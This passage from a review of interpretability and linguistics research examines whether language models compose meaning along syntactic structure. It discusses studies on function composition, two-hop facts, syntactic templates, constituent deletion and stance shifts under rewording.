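The original meanings were always easier to recover, which suggests that the model represents something about what the commands do. Control tasks with random answers couldn't have tested this, because they would have removed the connection between a program's form and its results. A probe for a program's syntax tree couldn't have either. It might show that a model groups y × 2 together in x + y × 2, but the tree would be the same if × meant division.

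The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The two-layer probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, so it could learn much of the new meaning from the same hidden states. The larger drops in the last column may partly reflect a harder task, because the two marker commands don't affect anything the probes had to predict under the original meanings, but after the reassignment every command turns or moves the robot. The prompt may also favour the original meanings, because it shows where the robot ends up under them. A model that merely kept this information in its hidden states would make the last steps of the original path easier to predict.

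The training history gives some further support. The model learned much of the programs' form before it learned what the commands do. It first learned to write varied programs that resembled its training data, while its accuracy rose only from 10% to 25%. In the last quarter of training, accuracy rose to over 90%, and the probes' scores rose with it. The gap between the original and swapped meanings also grew with accuracy.

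These programs have no loops or nested parts, so their derivation is a chain in which each command changes the result of the last. The experiment therefore tests whether a model represents intermediate meanings, but not whether it combines them along a branching tree. Jin and Rinard also didn't change the model's representation of the robot's position to see whether the model would write a different program.

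### Two steps or one?

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for intermediate results in ordinary language models. They used 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one, f gives the antonym of an English word and g translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, f gives a film's director and g the director's year of birth, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. The prompt gives ten examples, such as films paired with the correct years, and then a new film, without mentioning directors.

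Models often fail these multi-step tasks even when they can do each step separately. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed in 20% to 100% of the cases where it could do every step, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest (405 billion parameters).

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied how the 3-billion-parameter model reaches its correct answers using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers to show which words they would predict. In the antonym task, "authentic" became prominent before "auténtico" did. In the film task, the director's name never became prominent. In 82% of all examples, the intermediate result was either clearly visible or almost absent, which suggests that the model has two distinct ways of reaching an answer. Accuracy differed only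 slightly between tasks in which the intermediate result was visible and the rest.

The route a model took was related to the geometry of its word vectors. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector t to the input's vector gives roughly the vector of the answer. Suppose one film is (1, 4) and its answer is (6, 5), and another is (2, 3) and its answer is (7, 4). Then t = (5, 1) works for both. The better a fixed vector fitted a task, the less sign there was of an intermediate result. Across 12 tasks, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in these signs, but only 30% with a different way of reading the hidden states. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat some combinations as single units, much as people learn idioms whole, and use separate steps for combinations they represent less well. But a fixed vector may also fit well just because a task's answers resemble one another, as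 birth years do.

The logit lens could also miss a director stored in a form unlike an output word. An intervention gives better evidence, at least for the antonym tasks. The researchers took a hidden state from a run translating one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run translating another word's antonym into Spanish. If the state contains "practical", the Spanish run should now favour "práctico". The original answer became much less likely and the new Spanish word more likely, though the rise was only about a fifth as large as the fall. The German word rose slightly more than the new Spanish one, so the state carried more than the antonym. Still, the model seems to use the antonym as an intermediate step.

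None of these prompts contains a phrase like "the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*", so there is no parse tree to follow. The results show that a model can apply one function after another, but may skip the intermediate result even when the task has two obvious steps. Likewise, a model might not compute the meaning of a phrase from its parts, even when the phrase has two obvious ones.

### When a known fact doesn't work as the second step

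In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why models fail to combine facts they know. They trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, which we can imagine as "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is Acme". They also trained it to answer two-step questions, such as who employs Ann's mother. The model saw every fact on its own during training, but they left 5% of the facts out of the two-step training questions.

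| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step training | Used in two-step training | Perfect | 100% |
| Reserved | Used in two-step training | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-step training | Reserved | Near chance | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model could use a reserved fact as the first step but not as the second. Zhang and colleagues traced this to which layers retrieve the fact. In a two-step question, the model has a hidden state for Beth by layer 5, and the upper layers then have to find her employer. But when the model learns "Beth's employer is Acme" in isolation, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from a hidden state for Beth.

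Two further experiments support this explanation. Training only the upper layers to use the reserved facts in this form greatly improved the results. So did the looped model, which runs its input through the same layers twice and can therefore use in the second step what it learned for the first. The loop also helped on sentences based on real facts, though a similar model got only 66% right when both facts were reserved.

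A semantic derivation applies the same few operations repeatedly, each time to earlier results. An ordinary Transformer has different weights in each layer, so an operation it has learned in one layer isn't automatically available in the next. It could compute the meaning of a small phrase correctly and still be unable to use the result inside a larger one.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the hidden state for Beth with one from a different fact, such as "Carl's boss is Beth". Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, but later the model still answered "Acme", as compositionality requires when a part is replaced by another with the same meaning. The model's state for "Ann's mother" had come to represent Beth, however the question identified her. Adding noise to the state reduced accuracy, so the model depends on that state. Within this small artificial language, the model comes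 close to meeting the third claim, that a network computes the meaning of a part and then uses it to compute the meaning of the whole.

### Recombining grammatical transformations

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) went back to English sentences but specified each grammatical step. They used ten transformations based on Chomsky's early theories, such as forming a passive or a question. Another turns "It seems that John is honest" into "John seems to be honest". The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote most of the 22,981 sentence pairs from instructions and examples.

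They first examined Pythia 410M at different stages of its original training. For each pair, they averaged each sentence's hidden states and subtracted one average from the other. The differences formed a separate cluster for each transformation and grew during training, rising sharply about halfway through. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of structural knowledge. But each transformation also tends to add or remove the same words, such as "it" and "that" in the example with "seems", so the clusters could reflect vocabulary. The differences could also have grown partly because the hidden states generally got larger, which the researchers don't appear to have corrected for.

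They then trained Llama 3 8B further to carry out transformations named in the prompt. Some prompts asked for two in a row, such as a passive followed by a question: "Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?" The table gives results, in per cent, for the best-performing version, which adjusted only a small share of the model's parameters.

| Task | Exactly right | At least 80% word overlap |
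|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| Familiar pair | 0.0 | 87.0 |
| Familiar pair, with the middle sentence | 82.7 | 84.6 |
| New pair | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| New pair, with the middle sentence | 4.9 | 9.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can't flexibly recombine what it has learned. Word overlap can't test this because it ignores word order. The exact scores do look like a failure to recombine, but the last row suggests another problem. The model got almost all of these items wrong, even though it already had the middle sentence and needed only one more transformation, which it can usually do. The unfamiliar combination of names in the prompt may have caused the errors. The researchers could check this by giving the model the two instructions one after the other.

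The meanings are also less controlled than the forms. One transformation turns "The book on the table disappeared" into "The book disappeared on the table". In the first sentence, "on the table" identifies the book by where it was, while in the second it would normally describe where the book disappeared. A model could learn the transformation perfectly and still be wrong to treat the two sentences as having the same meaning.

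### How much carries over to English?

Allen-Zhu and Li's results make it unlikely that English trees are too deep for language models. They report that a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank produces strings of only 28 tokens on average, and that a GPT-2 with about 100,000 parameters can learn it well. Their own artificial grammars needed a network hundreds of times larger. But shortcuts are also more likely to work on an easier language, so a network that needs something like dynamic programming for the artificial strings may not need it for English. *Opening the black box of language acquisition* (2024) argues more broadly that it is unclear what machines' performance on such artificial languages can teach us about the human capacity for language.

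Exact meanings also remove two difficulties of English. "Every student read a book" has two readings with the same surface tree, while an arithmetic expression has only one value. An English word may also contribute something different in each context, while a command to the robot always does the same thing.

Jin and Rinard's idea of changing the meaning without changing the form may still be useful. Researchers could tell a model that in an invented language "The actor blicked the chef" means that the chef thanked the actor. This sentence would have the same parse tree as "The actor thanked the chef" but the same meaning as "The chef thanked the actor". Researchers could then find the hidden states that identify the thanker in ordinary sentences and check whether the corresponding states in the new sentence identify the chef. If so, the model would be representing what the verb means, not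 just which noun is its subject.

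## Do a model's answers follow the grammatical form of the input or its meaning?

A model's outputs show which differences between inputs affect its answers, which hidden states alone can't show. In Denning and colleagues' study, swapping the two people in a sentence changed the hidden state less than making the sentence passive did, but we would have to ask the model who did what to find out whether it mixes up the two people. Outputs are also the only evidence outside researchers have about models like ChatGPT, whose hidden states aren't public.

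A model's answer reveals little about how the model reached it. If a model answers "the actor" when asked who thanked the chef, it may have computed the meaning of "thanked the chef", or it may have picked the noun before the verb. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by varying form and meaning separately. If a model follows meaning, its answer should stay the same when only the form changes, but not when a change turns the sentence into nonsense.

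### Keeping the form and changing the words

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in training text. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. One tested model answered "France" both to this question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but makes no sense.

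They suspected that models link templates to subject areas. If most training questions with a certain template are about geography, a model could learn to give a geographical answer to any question with that template.

To test this, they created training data with such a link. They took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a Wikipedia-based database and gave each type of fact its own template. A fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that individual words wouldn't reveal the subject area. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 such sentences and tested whether the models could supply the second name.

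The table gives the percentage accuracy of the version of the largest model (13 billion parameters) that was trained to follow instructions. The examples use the simpler question about Paris to show what changed in each condition.

| Condition | Example | Template from the same area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93 | 42 |
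| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same classes | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new template | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84 | 50 |

Shaib and colleagues report that using a template from another area lowered accuracy by about 0.40 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the instruction-following models, the drop was 0.37 to 0.54 in the first three conditions and smaller for paraphrases. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Antonyms barely lowered accuracy when the template came from the right area, which the researchers take as a sign that syntax can override meaning.

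However, the models can't have relied on word classes alone. Substituting random words kept the template intact but reduced accuracy to between 13% and 24%. The models must also have needed some familiar wording, perhaps the small grammatical words that remain when synonyms or antonyms replace the others.

The vague wording also makes the drop less surprising. Paris has a "fundamental association" with France, but also with Europe and the Seine. During training, the form of the sentence was the main clue to which kind of answer was correct, so using it helped the models predict the answer. The experiment shows that models readily learn a link between form and subject area when their training data contains one, but not that they rely on form over meaning when the meaning is enough to determine the answer.

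### Templates in released models

Shaib and colleagues then tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training examples that combines each task with a fixed set of templates. One task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative. With synonyms in place of the original words, these were the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Template from the same area | Template from another area |
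|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 33 |

The way the researchers sorted the templates could have produced much of this gap. They couldn't see exactly which templates had appeared with which examples in each model's training data, so they counted a template as "from the same area" if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as "from another area" if it didn't. If a model handles one template better than another regardless of subject, it will probably also do better when that template's words are replaced with synonyms. A gap will then appear even if the model has learned no link between templates and subject areas.

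Many of the scores are also simple fractions, such as 0.33, 0.50 and 0.83, which suggests that some conditions contained very few prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They didn't test reasoning models.

Even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence that a model combines meanings along a parse tree, because a template is a flat sequence that doesn't show which words belong together. "The guy caught the rat with a scar" and "The guy caught the rat with a trap" have the same template but different trees, since "with a scar" describes the rat, while "with a trap" describes how the guy caught it.

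### Deleting words after one example

Another experiment gives more reason to think that models are sensitive to phrases. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) told people and language models that a man called John speaks in a special way, saying "she had" for "She had an idea". They then asked what John would say for "We put some orders together".

The instructions don't mention grammar or deleting words, and one example fits many possible rules. If the sentence is "We put some orders together", someone who answers "We put together" has deleted "some orders", which is a constituent, while someone who answers "We put some" has deleted "orders together", which isn't.

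Both people and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) deleted constituents more often than random choice would. On newspaper sentences, ChatGPT deleted a constituent in 61.8% of English tests and 47.3% of Chinese ones, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025). On simpler sentences, ChatGPT did so in 87% of English tests and 43% of Chinese ones, compared with 93% and 97% for people. Results for GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 were broadly similar to ChatGPT's.

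Liu and colleagues tested whether the participants could have relied on the kinds of words in the example and their positions in the sentence. They trained an LSTM given only word vectors and word positions. After one example it did no better than chance, and it needed about 50 to match people and ChatGPT. The published version of the study, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), replaced the LSTM with a GPT-2 that had no earlier language training. This model needed about 100 examples to match ChatGPT and 500 to match people.

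The researchers also looked for the property that best distinguishes the deleted strings from random ones. Whether a string was a constituent was generally a better guide than its length or its position in the sentence. For ChatGPT in Chinese, measures based on dependency trees did about as well as constituency.

These controls show that word vectors and positions aren't enough to learn the rule from a single example. But the model could still be using something else it learned from text, such as which words often occur together. A reader's comment on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) points out that constituents tend to contain such words and to make sense as units. A model could therefore delete the most "chunk-like" string without representing the sentence as a tree.

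One can delete either "the window" or "at the window" from "The old man looked at the window". Both people and ChatGPT were more likely to keep the preposition when it often goes with the verb, as "at" does with "look".

The same sentences also provide evidence against a simple preference for chunks. In "She had an idea", the deleted phrase, "an idea", is both a noun phrase and the part of the tree directly below the verb phrase. In the sentence about the old man, a rule of deleting the noun phrase removes "the window", while a rule of deleting the part directly below the verb phrase removes "at the window". People and ChatGPT favoured the second rule in English and the first in Chinese, even when the sentences had the same structure and word order in both languages. A preference for familiar chunks doesn't obviously explain why a model would choose different levels of the same tree in the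 two languages.

### Reconstructing a tree from deletions

Liu and colleagues also used the deletions to reconstruct whole trees. They paired each test sentence with many different examples, which led participants to delete different parts of it. Suppose that in 1,000 tests of "John found the cat", participants delete these strings:

- "the cat" 530 times
- "found the cat" 440 times
- "John found" 30 times

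The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two strings as constituents, so it explains 97% of the deletions. The tree [[John found] [the cat]] contains the first and third, so it explains 56%. An algorithm searches all trees in which each phrase splits into two parts and picks the one that explains the most deletions.

The best trees explained about 80% of the deletions, for both people and ChatGPT. They also shared more constituents with linguists' trees for the same sentences than expected by chance.

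ChatGPT's deletions probably weren't based just on explicit knowledge of grammar that it could have learned from grammar books and annotated texts. When the researchers asked it to parse the sentences explicitly, its trees matched the linguists' about as well as the trees reconstructed from its deletions did. But the two kinds of tree often differed, and the reconstructed trees better explained what people deleted.

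The reconstruction doesn't show that ChatGPT ever represented a whole tree at once. Each deletion reveals one phrase, and the algorithm assembles the tree from many separate tests. A model that recognised individual phrases but never connected them might produce the same results.

### Does a preference for phrases show that a model composes meaning?

Deleting a phrase doesn't require knowing what it means. ChatGPT tended to delete constituents even from nonsense sentences like "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", although it often refused to respond to them.

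Liu and colleagues tested the role of meaning more directly with ambiguous sentences like the two about the rat. "The rat with a scar" is a sensible phrase, but "the rat with a trap" isn't, because "with a trap" describes how the rat was caught. If participants choose phrases according to what the sentence means, they should delete the first string more often than the second.

Native English speakers showed no significant difference, and ChatGPT deleted the strings slightly more often when they *didn't* make sense as phrases. Only people who spoke English as a second language deleted them more often when they did, as expected. The researchers suggest that native speakers may not have worked out which reading was intended, since the task didn't require it. The same could be true of ChatGPT, so it might still understand the sentences if someone asked about them. But the result shows that a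 strong preference for constituents can appear without any sign that the meaning of the sentence determines them.

A reviewer asked why such an unusual task should count as active use of language. The researchers replied that "active" meant that a representation directly influences behaviour, unlike a tree that a probe can read but the model may not use. They also changed "active language use" to the more modest "actively contribute to behavior". In this sense, the experiment supports the claim that models use information about phrases, though nobody confirmed this by changing that information inside a model. The experiment doesn't test whether models combine meanings in the order of the tree.

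### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) took the opposite approach to Shaib and colleagues and tried to change only the form. They started with 239 political statements from online tools that help voters choose a party. They asked four models, Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 14 billion), to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

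Four kinds of rewording were meant to preserve the meaning. The table shows simplified examples, starting from "Organisers should be able to request a certificate". The last column gives the typical shift in points for the least and most affected models, calculated from the variances the researchers report.

| Rewording | Example | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A certificate should be able to be requested by organisers. | 0.4–1.1 |
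| Cleft with "it" | It is a certificate that organisers should be able to request. | 0.6–1.2 |
| Cleft with "what" | What organisers should be able to request is a certificate. | 0.6–1.2 |
| Verb replaced by verb and noun | Organisers should be able to make a request for a certificate. | 0.3–0.6 |

Huang and colleagues averaged 30 sampled answers to each prompt, so little of these shifts is due to chance. The statement's content still affected the answers more than its wording did.

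They also tested two rewordings that reverse the meaning, by adding "not" or by using an opposite such as "unable". A model makes an error if it doesn't switch sides after a reversal, or if it does switch after any other rewording. Depending on the rewording, the error rate ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% for the smaller Gemma model and from 0% to 14.3% for the larger Qwen model, with reversals causing the most errors.

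Larger models made fewer errors, but the comparison overstates their advantage. It includes only pairs in which the model took a clear side both times, and the larger models were more often neutral or undecided. The larger Gemma took a clear side in just over half of cases, while the smaller one nearly always did.

The rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly. A cleft such as "It is a certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests a certificate rather than something else, such as a test result, so someone could agree with the original statement and disagree with this one. "Make a request for" adds no such contrast. In all four models, the clefts caused the largest shifts and "make a request for" the smallest, as we would expect if the models were partly responding to these differences in meaning. Huang and colleagues checked the rewordings by hand but acknowledge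 that small changes in meaning may remain. The passive is better evidence of sensitivity to form, although some passives are so awkward that they may have confused the models.

### Where in the model does the stance shift?

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find which parts of the models are responsible for these shifts. They copied internal states from a run on the original statement into a run on the reworded one. Replacing the whole output of a middle or later layer restored the original stance best. Replacing only the output of the layer's attention or feed-forward block had much less effect.

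The researchers made this replacement only at the last position of the prompt, because the two versions of a statement often differ in length. By the later layers, the state at that position may already contain the finished answer, so replacing it would restore the original stance regardless of where the rewording had its effect. This would also explain why the results looked much the same for negations, clefts and passives. The researchers say they found places where a replacement is enough to restore the stance, but did not find where the shift begins.

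### Getting the phrases right and the answer wrong

A model can respect constituents and still be misled by form, because constituents are part of a sentence's form. It could correctly divide "The chef was thanked by the actor" into phrases and still answer that the chef did the thanking, because the subject usually names the doer. It could also find every phrase in a political statement but agree more or less strongly because of a cleft's unusual emphasis.

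A model can also use different information for different tasks. It might rely on phrases to work out John's way of speaking, where nothing else explains the example, and on a familiar template to answer a question about Paris, where the template usually gives the right answer. These studies tested different models, so we don't know how often one model does both. But ChatGPT's choices in the sentences about the rat are close to an example. It treated "the rat with a trap" as a phrase, which the grammar allows, even though the sensible reading of the sentence doesn't contain that phrase.
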